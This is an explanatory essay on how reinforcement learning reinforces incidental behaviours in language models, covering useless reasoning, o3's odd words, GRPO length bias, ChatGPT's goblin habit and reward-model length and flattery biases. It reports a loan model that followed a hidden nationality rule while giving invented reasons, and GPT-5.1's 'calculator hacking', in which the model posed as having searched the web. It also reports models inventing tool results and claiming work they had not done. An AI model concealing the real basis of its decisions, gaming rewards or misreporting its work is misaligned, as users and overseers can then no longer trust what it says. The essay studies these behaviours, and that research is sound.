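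In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the practice questions with random strings of tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning, the model's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they also removed the instruction, no run scored above 23%. The model couldn't have learned to solve problems from random strings, so the training must have brought out something it could already do when asked for mathematics. Whether this happened in a given run depended heavily on chance.

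## Reasoning text that does no work

Training on random rewards made Qwen write more Python code that never ran. Rewards for correct answers can also strengthen useless words in a reasoning model's chain of thought, the hundreds or thousands of words it may write before it answers. This happens because the grader usually checks only the final answer, and GRPO then gives every token before that answer the same advantage.

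A useless token's probability can drift a long way before the updates to it cancel out, especially at points where success is already likely. Suppose half the answers to a question are correct, so correct answers have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1, and the model gets the right answer 95% of the time once it has found the key step. Whatever word it writes next then receives an average credit of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. On average, choosing a word therefore makes it more likely, whether or not it is useful, as with the two equal actions of the agent without a baseline. This happens because the group's average reward, a reasonable baseline for the whole answer, is too low for the words after the key step.

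### A hidden rule for approving loans

Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *do models say what they learn*, used GRPO to train a small chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to judge loan applications. Each application gave the person's age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. The model had to write out its reasoning and then recommend approval or rejection. The hidden rule for a correct answer was to approve every Canadian and reject every American.

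The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps and followed it on 99.5% of 2,000 new applications, but it never gave nationality as a reason. It mentioned nationality in 43.9% of its answers, about as often as before training, usually while summarizing the application. The reasons it did give changed to fit the recommendation. For example, one applicant spent about $1,100 a year more than he earned. The model's answer treated this as a minor concern when the application listed him as Canadian, but cited a high risk of default when it listed him as American.

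A 2025 essay, *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, proposed that much reasoning text is left over from earlier in training. At first, training reinforces certain reasoning because it appears alongside correct answers. Later, the model learns to get the answer directly from the prompt, and the reasoning stops affecting the reward. The model keeps writing it because leaving it out doesn't increase the reward. The essay compares such text to vestigial organs, which remain after they have lost their function.

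If this is right, the trained loan model should do nearly as well without reasoning first. Arditi tested this for the essay by making the model start its response with the recommendation. The model then followed the rule 73.6% of the time with the original instructions, which asked for reasoning, and 81.3% of the time with instructions that asked only for a recommendation.

The essay concludes that the model mostly doesn't need its reasoning, and attributes the drop to unfamiliarity, since the model had always reasoned before answering in training. The improvement with the changed instructions fits that explanation. But if half the applicants were Canadian, guessing would score 50%, so the model lost between a third and a half of its advantage over guessing. The reasoning may therefore still have contributed to the model's accuracy. An experimenter could check by getting the model used to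 answering immediately on an unrelated task and then repeating the test.

Another test suggests that the model did use its reasoning. Arditi and colleagues took 1,200 answers whose reasoning didn't mention nationality, switched the nationality in the application, and had the model make a new recommendation based on the old reasoning. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, whereas a model that ignored its reasoning would have reversed nearly all of them.

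Commenters pointed out that the reasoning often ends by nearly stating the verdict, for example by calling the applicant likely to repay. The model may decide from the nationality, write reasons to match, and then take the verdict from its own text. In follow-up tests, Arditi let the model add to the old reasoning after the switch, and 75% of the recommendations stayed the same. When the model kept only the first half of the reasoning and rewrote the rest, 37% stayed the same. The verdict therefore seems to form gradually as the model writes, with the nationality continuing to influence the new text. The model often doesn't need its reasoning to reach a verdict, but it relies on the reasoning when it's there.

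### Reasons that went with reward

Arditi and colleagues also trained the model on rules based on other attributes, including income and education. Before each training run, they measured how strongly using the attribute as a reason correlated with getting the right answer. Their measure, the phi coefficient, is closely related to contingency:

$$\varphi = \Delta P\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}}$$

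Here $p$ is the share of answers that use the reason, $q$ is the share that are correct, and $\Delta P$ is the contingency between the reason and a correct answer. Reasons with a positive correlation tended to become more frequent during training, and those with a negative correlation less frequent.

*Vestigial reasoning in RL* illustrates this with two opposite rules for approving people. If the rule is to approve those who earn more than they spend, an untrained model that considers income will probably get the answer right. If the rule is to approve those who spend more than they earn, considering income will probably lead the model to the wrong answer, and it will do better if it plays down income or gets distracted by something else, such as a master's degree.

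This differs from accidental reinforcement because the reasons probably affected the answers early in training, so they began as rewarded side behaviors even if they later stopped affecting the answers. The evidence for this pattern is preliminary because the changes were modest and the researchers relied on another language model to judge whether an answer used an attribute. That model sometimes counted a reason as used even when the loan model applied it inconsistently.

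### What a length penalty would remove

A commenter on the essay argued that useless reasoning would mostly disappear if training penalized long answers. The essay's author agreed that it probably would, but advised against a penalty because the model might learn to pack its reasoning into text that people can't read. In the loan task, the model might stop writing reasons altogether, which would remove even an unreliable record of what it had once considered.

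A penalty removes text that adds less reward than the penalty subtracts, even if the text adds some. The loan model wrote about 300 tokens of reasoning. With a penalty of 0.001 per token, skipping the reasoning would save 0.3 points of reward but, going by the 81.3% result, lower the average reward for correct answers by about 0.18, so the model would get more reward overall by not reasoning. With a penalty of 0.0005 per token, skipping it would save only 0.15, and the model would get less reward overall.

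On harder tasks, a strong length penalty can also remove useful reasoning. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compared several ways of controlling length and found that accuracy in mathematics and programming was highest at an intermediate length.

Text can even be useful when its content is irrelevant. Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small models to find paths through mazes. Models trained on step-by-step records of a search algorithm did much better than models trained only on the solutions. But models trained on records unrelated to the maze being solved did about as well as those trained on correct records, and sometimes better. These models learned from examples instead of rewards, so the experiment doesn't explain how reinforcement learning might produce irrelevant text. But it does show that if removing text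 lowers a model's accuracy, that doesn't prove the model was following the argument in the text.

### Odd words

Some models' reasoning becomes hard to read. OpenAI's o3 model wrote passages that repeated words such as "illusions", "overshadow" and "disclaim" many times. According to *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025), "marinade" was over 8,000 times as common in o3's reasoning about science questions as in ordinary text. The essay gives several possible explanations, including these five.

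| Explanation | Why the odd words appear | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| New language | They express ideas more efficiently than English | Removing them greatly reduces accuracy |
| Spandrels | They happened to accompany good reasoning | Removing them has little or no effect |
| Context refresh | Filler helps the model get away from an unproductive line of thought | They come in long stretches, and removing them reduces accuracy somewhat |
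| Natural drift | Nothing keeps the wording close to ordinary English | Requiring ordinary language costs nothing |
| Conflicting habits | Two learned ways of proceeding interfere with each other | They appear mainly on unusual questions |

In evolutionary biology, a spandrel is a feature that arose as a by-product of something else. 1a3orn compares the odd words to the red socks an athlete happened to wear in some important wins and now wears to every big game. This is accidental reinforcement, which the low baseline after a key step could make more likely.

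A comment on the essay quotes a similar observation from Meta, which was training a model to write code. Gibberish usually lowered the reward and became rarer at first, but it could increase later when some successful attempts contained it. This resembles Skinner's account of his pigeons, though Meta mentioned it only in passing.

Drift alone doesn't seem to explain all of the odd words, because DeepSeek found that rewarding its R1 model for keeping to one language slightly reduced performance. Testing the other explanations by removing the odd words has the same problem as making the loan model answer immediately. A model used to writing those words may do worse without them simply because the situation is unfamiliar.

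A popular version of the new-language explanation is that length penalties lead models to compress their reasoning. *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought* (2026) tested this on DeepSeek V3.2, whose training included such a penalty. The model solved puzzles about the order of events named after animals. As it went on, it dropped verbs and the spaces after commas and shortened the animals' names.

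The penalty counts tokens, and the shortened names didn't save any. "Dog" is one token, but the model's abbreviation "Dg" is two. "Cat" and "Ct" are one token each. One passage took 92 tokens with the abbreviations and 89 with the full names.

According to the essay, the model was imitating notes that people write when working quickly. It also occasionally made mistakes common in typed Chinese, such as replacing a character with one that sounds the same. The model doesn't type, so it probably learned these mistakes from human text. The shorthand therefore looks more like a habit the model already had than a new language. However, dropping verbs saves tokens, so the length penalty may have encouraged this style even if it didn't create it.

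Compression is an even worse explanation for o3's repetitions, since repeating a word takes more tokens. One commenter, who had worked on a study of o3's reasoning, attributed the repetitions almost entirely to safety training after the main reinforcement learning. According to this commenter, o3 used some words in unusual senses before the safety training but repeated them less. If the commenter is right, the repetitions may not have come from rewards for correct answers. Another commenter noted that some of the same odd words appear in GPT-5's reasoning. A model trained on an older model's reasoning could pick up odd words from it without any accident in its own training.

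### Credit for slips in correct answers

Accidental credit can also go to a single token. In *STAPO*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) examined very unlikely tokens that models wrote at points where the prediction of the next token was otherwise fairly certain. In one example, the model wrote a token with a probability of 0.0003% when the leading candidate had 88%. If the final answer is still correct, training makes the unlikely token more likely. Liu, He and colleagues call such tokens spurious and found that they made up only about 0.01% of the tokens in training.

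Rare tokens can have a large effect because a reward changes their probabilities more. Let $\pi$ be the probability of the token the model chose and $\pi_n$ the probability of each token it could have chosen. The size of the push on the network's output scores is

$$|A|\,\sqrt{1 - 2\pi + \sum_n \pi_n^2}$$

where $A$ is the advantage. Suppose $A$ is 1 and the leading candidate has a probability of 99%. If the model chooses it, the push is about 0.01. If the model instead chooses a token with a probability of 0.2%, the push is about 1.4, over 100 times as large. The difference Liu, He and colleagues measured in actual training was much smaller. Spurious tokens had gradients only about 17% larger than likely tokens at points where the model was unsure.

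To fix this, they skipped the updates that would have made spurious tokens more likely. They tested the change on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Average accuracy on six sets of math problems was 8 to 9 percentage points higher than with JustRL, the training recipe they had modified. When they chose settings that kept the models from sampling the least likely tokens, the advantage shrank to about 2 to 4 points. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the models writing fewer unlikely tokens.

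The improvement doesn't prove that spurious tokens contribute nothing to correct answers. The researchers judged the tokens' contribution from examples and didn't test whether removing them from finished solutions changed the answers. The most common spurious tokens included digits and the words "Wait", "But" and "Since". "Wait" often comes just before a model corrects a mistake, so it may sometimes be useful. Rare tokens in general clearly can be useful, because skipping the updates for all of them made the models worse than the best existing method.

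The remedy also skips the credit for a spurious token in a correct answer but keeps the penalty for one in a wrong answer. If the token has no effect, credit and penalty would otherwise cancel on average, so skipping only the credit steadily discourages such tokens. The models may have improved for this reason, even if accidental credit had done little harm.

### Answers that grow because of the formula

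Useless text can also increase because of how the training formula spreads the reward. The original version of GRPO divides each answer's advantage by its length, so every token in answer $i$ has a weight of

$$\frac{A_i}{L_i}$$

where $L_i$ is the number of tokens. If we count words for simplicity, a penalty of 1 comes to 0.01 per word in a 100-word answer but only 0.001 per word in a 1,000-word answer.

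Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, pointed out that dividing by length favors long wrong answers and short right ones. If a model will fail whether it stops soon or keeps writing, training discourages stopping after 100 words ten times as strongly as going on for 1,000. The model therefore becomes relatively more likely to keep writing when it is heading for a wrong answer. When it is heading for a right one, the same division encourages it to finish quickly.

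The overall effect on length depends on the balance between these two tendencies. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) explains that training only on wrong answers encourages longer outputs and training only on right answers encourages shorter ones. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a related method that learned from both produced longer answers than one that learned only from right answers. But *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias matters little in GRPO, because the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly balance. It argues that the bias is more serious in GSPO, a variant that limits updates for whole answers instead of single tokens.

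*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* found that a Qwen3 model trained with GRPO's division by length tended to write longer wrong answers than right ones. This alone doesn't show that the division was responsible, because hard problems take longer to work through and models get more of them wrong.

Liu, Chen and colleagues tested the effect directly by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition math problems with the original GRPO and with a version they called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"). Each correct answer earned 1 and each wrong answer 0, so nothing in the reward favored length. With both methods, answers grew longer as the reward rose. With the original GRPO they kept growing after progress slowed, while with Dr. GRPO they grew much less. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers substantially shorter on five sets of test problems, without reducing accuracy.

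Removing the division by length therefore reduced the growth but did not eliminate it. Some of the remaining growth may be useful, since working through more steps can help a model solve harder problems. Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the experiment changed two things at once. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. With eight answers, the standard deviation is 0.5 if four are correct but only 0.33 if one is, so dividing by it enlarges the updates more for the harder question. To measure the effect of the length division alone, an experimenter would have to remove the two divisions separately.

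The result affects how to interpret DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning straight after pretraining. Its answers grew steadily longer during training, and many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning to reflect on its work. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that the starting model already wrote phrases such as "Aha" and "Wait" before any reinforcement learning. The trained model reflected more often, but this did not necessarily make its answers more accurate. The formula may have caused part of the growth in length. That part would then have a different cause from rats' drinking between food pellets and from the long answers that models learn from raters' preferences.

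Liu, Chen and colleagues found the same division in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, although PPO's formula doesn't include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where text comes in blocks of equal length and dividing by that length weights every token equally. In reinforcement learning, answers vary in length, so the same division gives tokens in short and long answers different weights. Dr. GRPO fixes this by dividing by a constant instead.

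## ChatGPT's goblins and false web searches

Outsiders can only guess where o3's odd words came from, because they can't see which answers earned rewards during training. When ChatGPT began using goblins, gremlins and other creatures as metaphors, OpenAI could check its own records. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced the habit to a reward for a playful writing style.

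### How OpenAI noticed the goblins

OpenAI first clearly saw the pattern in November 2025, after releasing GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked the company to include both words in the check. Since the release, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

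OpenAI's written account doesn't include how common the words were originally. If "goblin" had appeared in one of every 100,000 answers, a 175% rise would bring it to fewer than three in 100,000. The before-and-after comparison also doesn't control for what users asked, so different questions could explain some of the change. OpenAI did not find the numbers especially alarming at the time.

GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, mentioned the creatures even more often. This time OpenAI found that the mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Choosing it gave the model instructions to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor", to undercut pretension with playful language, and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Per response,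 the word was therefore about 78 times as frequent with the Nerdy personality as without it:

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78$$

The instructions alone could explain part of this difference, since a model told to be playful will probably joke about goblins more often. But they don't explain why the mentions kept increasing from one model to the next. OpenAI suspected that training models to follow personality instructions was amplifying the habit.

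### Comparing answers to the same task

To test this, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to go through answers the model had written during reinforcement learning. Codex compared the answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. For each reward signal, the quantity of interest is the difference in average score:

$$\text{uplift} = \bar{r}_{\text{with the word}} - \bar{r}_{\text{without the word}}$$

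This is much like contingency, with average scores in place of probabilities of reward.

Comparing answers to the same task matters because some tasks call for goblins more than others. Suppose half the training answers are fantasy stories, which score 0.8 on average, and half are tax advice, which scores 0.4. Half of the stories mention goblins, as does 1% of the tax advice, and the word doesn't affect the score of either. If we pool all the answers, those with goblins average 0.79 and those without average 0.53, so goblins appear to add 0.26 to the score, even though the difference within each task is zero.

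The reward signal OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out in the audit. It gave higher average scores to answers with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets.

OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but there must be at least 21 to produce this percentage, and 16 of them showed a positive difference if there were exactly 21. If positive and negative differences were equally likely, 16 or more of the 21 would be positive about 1.3% of the time. The audit apparently covered several reward signals, which makes a chance finding more likely. With ten signals, at least one would produce a result this strong by chance about 12% of the time. But OpenAI suspected the personality training before it ran the audit, so it probably didn't just pick out a lucky result.

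The percentage also doesn't measure how much the words raised the score. A dataset would count as positive whether the bonus was tiny or large. OpenAI writes that it had unknowingly given "particularly high rewards" for metaphors with creatures, but it didn't publish how large those rewards were.

Even a large difference wouldn't prove that the word "goblin" itself raised the score. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was supposed to favor playfulness. Scoring the same answers with and without the goblin would isolate the word's effect, but OpenAI's account describes no such test. OpenAI later identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics too, although most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate. These other creatures suggest that the reward favored whimsy more broadly.

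The habit could grow in either case. OpenAI hasn't said which training method it used here, but any method that strengthens whole answers, as GRPO does, would strengthen the goblin mention along with the rest of the joke. The goblins were therefore a rewarded side behavior in the Nerdy personality.

### How the habit spread

A third of the goblin mentions came from responses without the Nerdy personality, although OpenAI had applied the Nerdy reward only to responses with it. To see whether the habit was spreading, the company tracked the creature words during training, with and without the Nerdy instructions. Mentions increased together in both cases, and by nearly the same proportion.

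The way a language model chooses its words suggests a reason. The network gives each possible next token a score $z$, and the token's probability is

$$P = \frac{e^{z}}{e^{z} + S}$$

where $S$ is the sum of the same exponential over all the other tokens. Suppose "goblin" starts with a probability of 1% at some point in a Nerdy answer and 0.01% at a similar point in an ordinary one. If training raises the word's score by 1.1 in both places, its probability roughly triples in both, because $e^{1.1}$ is about 3. It goes to about 3% in the Nerdy answer and 0.03% in the ordinary one.

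The same weights produce answers with and without the Nerdy instructions, so an update made for one kind can easily change the other. If no reward discouraged the word "goblin" elsewhere, training did little to limit its increased use to answers with the Nerdy instructions, though the network could have learned to do so. We would expect the nearly equal proportions if training mostly raised the word's score everywhere.

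OpenAI also describes a second route, the reuse of the model's own writing. Developers often use answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate text. If some highly rewarded answers mention goblins, the examples will too, and the model trained on them will mention goblins more often. Its answers may then become examples as well. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin".

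A made-up example shows how quickly goblin mentions could become more common. Suppose one answer in 1,000 mentions a goblin, and the developers keep 25% of ordinary answers as training examples but 40% of those with goblins, because they score higher. About 1.6 in 1,000 of the training examples will then mention a goblin. If each new model mentions goblins as often as its training examples do, and the developers select from its answers in the same way, the share grows by a factor of about 1.6 each round. After five rounds, about one answer in 100 mentions a goblin.

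Reuse could also spread the habit beyond the Nerdy personality. Once examples of ordinary conversations mention goblins, the model learns by imitation to mention them there, even without a reward for doing so. Those examples remain after the original reward is removed.

OpenAI's measurements show that goblins were concentrated in Nerdy responses, that answers with the creature words scored higher, that use of the words rose in parallel without the Nerdy instructions, and that the words were present in GPT-5.5's training data. OpenAI inferred that the Nerdy reward caused the increase in responses without those instructions, and writes only that the evidence "suggests" this. Another reward in the same training run could also have produced the parallel increase by favoring creatures with and without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI's account does not say how the other reward signals scored the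 words.

OpenAI could settle whether the Nerdy reward caused goblins to spread to ordinary answers by training two copies of a model identically, except that only one would receive the reward. If goblins became more common in ordinary answers only in that copy, the reward must be the cause. To measure how much reuse contributed, a third copy could receive the reward but learn from examples without creature words. OpenAI reports no such experiment, which would be expensive for a model of this size but feasible on a smaller one.

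If the company's explanation is right, the goblins in ordinary conversations fit the definition of superstitious behavior, since they had no effect on reward there. But they did not arise the way Skinner proposed, because the reward in the Nerdy conversations depended on them.

### Removing the goblins

Creature mentions from GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version that reasons before it answers, dropped after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. OpenAI made this change after the model's release, so it is a fairly direct test of what the personality contributed. The drop fits the finding that Nerdy responses contained most of the goblin mentions.

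The company also removed the reward signal that favored creatures and filtered training data containing the words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, so the habit clearly no longer depended on the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI's results don't show how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from the reward and how much from the reused examples, because the model could have picked it up from both.

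OpenAI's employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. The company then added a line to the model's standing instructions there. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports that the line prohibited the model from mentioning goblins, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Users soon found the line and posted about it. OpenAI also published a command that lets users run Codex without the line.

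An instruction like this can hide a habit without changing the weights that produce it. It also covers only what it mentions. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn using typed characters and got something that looked more like a goblin. This may just have been a bad drawing, since unicorns are hard to draw that way.

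Filtering the training data addresses a cause, but removing every mention of a creature also removes appropriate ones, such as some mentions of frogs. OpenAI's account doesn't give how often a model trained entirely after these changes mentions goblins, so it doesn't show how well the changes worked.

### Searches that were only calculations

In another unintended behavior, GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browsing tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for information, which could mislead users. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), one of the safety reports it publishes with new models, lists this among deceptive behaviors as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations".

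The cause was reportedly a bug in training that rewarded superficial use of the web tool. If the reward depended only on using the tool, the model could earn it easily by entering a sum, which takes a single call and needs no useful web page. It would gain nothing by reading and comparing sources. This would make calculator hacking a rewarded side behavior, like the goblins, although here training seems to have rewarded the wrong thing because of an error rather than a matter of taste.

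OpenAI calls calculator hacking a form of reward hacking, but its published descriptions don't show whether the model deliberately exploited the reward. After the model's release, doing a calculation in the browser no longer earned a reward, so the behavior in ordinary conversations was at least partly a habit left over from training.

Measuring such a habit fairly requires giving different models the same conversations, which the early goblin count did not do. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes real conversations with an older model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next answer. An automated audit then looks for new kinds of misbehavior, and a grading model counts the known kinds. The graders for dishonest behavior can read the new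 model's reasoning as well as its answer, which helps them recognize a search that was really a calculation.

They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations in total, from August 2025 to March 2026. Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misbehavior they knew of in ChatGPT conversations over that period. They report that their audit would have found it before GPT-5.1's release. They tested this afterward, though, and on a single, fairly common behavior, so the result shows little about how well the audit would find rarer behaviors.

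### Calculator hacking in later models

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) identifies calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 as the most frequent misaligned behavior among the models it compares. That would put its rate above 322 per 100,000 answers, the rate at which GPT-5.4 presented facts that its own reasoning had marked as untrue. In GPT-5.2, calculator hacking fell to 11 per 100,000.

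Dishonest behavior in general also became less common. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.1 Thinking was deceptive in 7.7% of real conversations and GPT-5.2 Thinking in 1.6%. These figures include invented facts, overconfidence and false reports about tools, and OpenAI doesn't break them down. Calculator hacking was measured separately, so these figures can't show how much of the improvement came from its decline.

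Calculator hacking then became more common again in GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues had forecast its rate from simulated conversations and finalized the forecast before looking at the actual results. The table compares this forecast with their forecasts for some other false claims about the model's work, all per 100,000 answers.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
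|---|---|---|---|
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming to have done work it had not done | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Claiming to be working in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |

The forecast for calculator hacking was about 21 times too low, the largest error among the 20 tracked behaviors. An estimate that assumed GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have been off by a factor of only about three.

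Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT, not to changes in what users asked. They suspect the main problem was that they generated the answers with a different system from the one that serves users. This is plausible because the habit consists of calls to a browser, and even small changes in the browser's setup could affect it. But the same simulation predicted false reports about tools almost exactly, so a poor imitation of the tools in general can't be the whole explanation.

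OpenAI has not explained why the habit became more common again. The threefold increase is unlikely to be due to chance. The GPT-5.2 sample contained about 200,000 conversations, so a rate of 11 per 100,000 means roughly 22 cases, and random variation would typically change that by about five. But the new model may not be the only cause. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehavior often varied considerably while the same model was in use, partly because OpenAI changed the model's instructions.

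OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that some kinds of misaligned behavior became more common in the next model and others less common, but says the estimates are probably biased. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports no calculator hacking in simulated conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's main model in July 2026.

Finding no cases in a simulation doesn't prove that the habit is gone. A simulation of 100,000 answers, for example, would have about a 5% chance of missing a behavior that occurs in 3 of every 100,000 answers. The earlier simulation also found calculator hacking at only about one-twentieth of GPT-5.4's later real rate. OpenAI has since changed its method, and its simulated rates of misaligned behavior for GPT-5.5 were typically within a factor of 1.5 of the real ones. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore better evidence than the failed forecast for GPT-5.4,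 but only a count from real conversations could confirm it.

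## Length, formatting and flattery in preference-trained models

OpenAI designed the Nerdy reward to encourage playfulness, but it also encouraged mentions of goblins. Ordinary preference training can similarly reinforce unintended features that are much more common. The answer a rater prefers may be more accurate, but it may also be longer, contain more bullet points or agree more with the user. Raters usually don't record why they chose an answer, so the choice alone doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

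### How length becomes a habit

Suppose raters compare thousands of pairs of answers and always pick the better one. They don't care about length, but better answers are often more thorough, so the better answer is also the longer one in 70% of pairs. A reward model that could detect only length would fit these choices best by giving the longer answer a bonus $w$ such that

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-w}} = 0.7, \qquad w = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

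Real reward models also detect some signs of quality. Suppose this one can detect which answer is better organized, and the better-organized answer is the better one in 80% of pairs, whether or not it is longer. The best fit then gives a bonus of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, for organization and still gives 0.85 for length. Length keeps its full bonus because it provides evidence of quality that organization doesn't. The reward model could drop the length bonus only if it could always identify the better answer in other ways.

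During reinforcement learning, however, the language model can add words without improving the answer, and the reward model still gives a reward of 0.85 for them, which makes padding a rewarded side behavior.

How common the padding becomes depends on how hard the training pushes. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from a standard formula for the ideal result of preference training with the usual penalty for drift:

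$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the model before training, $r$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ is larger when the penalty is weaker. In the example, training multiplies the odds of a long answer over an equally good short one by (7/3)<sup>β</sup>. If the model initially wrote long answers half the time, a $\beta$ of 1 would raise their share to 70%, the same as in the rated pairs, and a $\beta$ of 5 would raise it to 98.6%. A moderate tendency in the ratings can therefore appear in almost all of the model's answers, even if the reward model fits the ratings as well as possible.

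### Early evidence on length

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained Llama models on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains people's choices between answers to general questions, and Stack ranks technical answers by users' votes. For RLCD, a program generated pairs of answers, for example by asking a model for an unhelpful answer to serve as the worse one.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
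|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the preferred answer was longer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens per answer, before and after training | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain left among answers of similar length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the untrained model, using the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
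| Win rate over the untrained model, using a reward for length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the increase in reward came from writing longer answers. A reward that measured only how close an answer came to a target length worked about as well as the learned reward on all three datasets. AI judges, which may favor length, decided which answers won. But the training seems to have done more than add words, because picking the longest of eight answers from the untrained model won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD. Many public versions of PPO divide by length, which may have contributed to the longer answers, but this can't explain why the reward models gave longer answers higher scores.

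The scores of WebGPT's reward model correlated most strongly with length, even though WebGPT's ratings favored longer answers the least. The model agreed with raters only 61.5% of the time, not much better than always picking the longer answer. Singhal and colleagues found that reward models were nearly undecided on most training pairs. When the models were confident, they usually favored the longer answer, including on pairs they got wrong. Length can dominate a reward model's scores when the model detects few other signs of quality.

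To see how much of the reward models' bias toward longer answers came from an imbalance in the ratings, researchers removed pairs of answers from the training data until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. On WebGPT, the correlation between length and reward fell to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy also fell, to 52.6%, barely above chance. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, so something other than the imbalance must have kept it high.

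### Changing one feature at a time

Longer answers usually differ from shorter ones in other ways. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore rewrote answers to change mainly one feature. They tested length, lists, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user, using 100 questions for each. For length, they had GPT-4o lengthen an answer and then shorten the result. They compared these two versions instead of using the original so that both would have the side effects of rewriting.

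Four reward models, all trained on the public Skywork preference dataset, scored the pairs. Three people also judged each pair, and the majority decided. Paid participants in the United States and Britain did this for most features, but the researchers judged the vague answers themselves because the questions required expertise. The researchers knew what the study was about, so their judgments are weaker evidence.

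The reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in only 33.7%. They scored the version with jargon higher in just under half of pairs (47.5%), while people preferred it in only 20.9%. They scored the vague version higher in about 61% of pairs, and their rankings differed from the human majority's in more than half of those pairs. They scored the version with a list higher in 89.5% of pairs, and people preferred it at about the same rate.

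People chose the more flattering version about half the time, and the reward models chose it slightly less often. Three language models used as judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose it about 75–85% of the time. Developers who replace human raters with AI judges may therefore get more flattery.

The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of all pairs, but this figure probably exaggerates their errors, because people also disagreed with each other. The published agreement rates imply that all three people made the same choice on about 16% of the length pairs and 22% of the flattery pairs, below the 25% expected if they had chosen at random. The overall percentages are more reliable than the comparisons of individual pairs, since random disagreement can't easily explain a gap as large as 60.1% versus 33.7%.

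Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the biases in 2,500 of the rated pairs used to train the reward models. When only one answer contained a list, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%. For length, vagueness and flattery, the correlation with people's choices was about the same in these pairs as in the rewritten ones. The ratings therefore don't seem to have favored length or vagueness in any simple way, although the reward models did. Averaged over the five features, the correlation with choices in the rewritten pairs was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models.

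### Agreeing with a wrong answer

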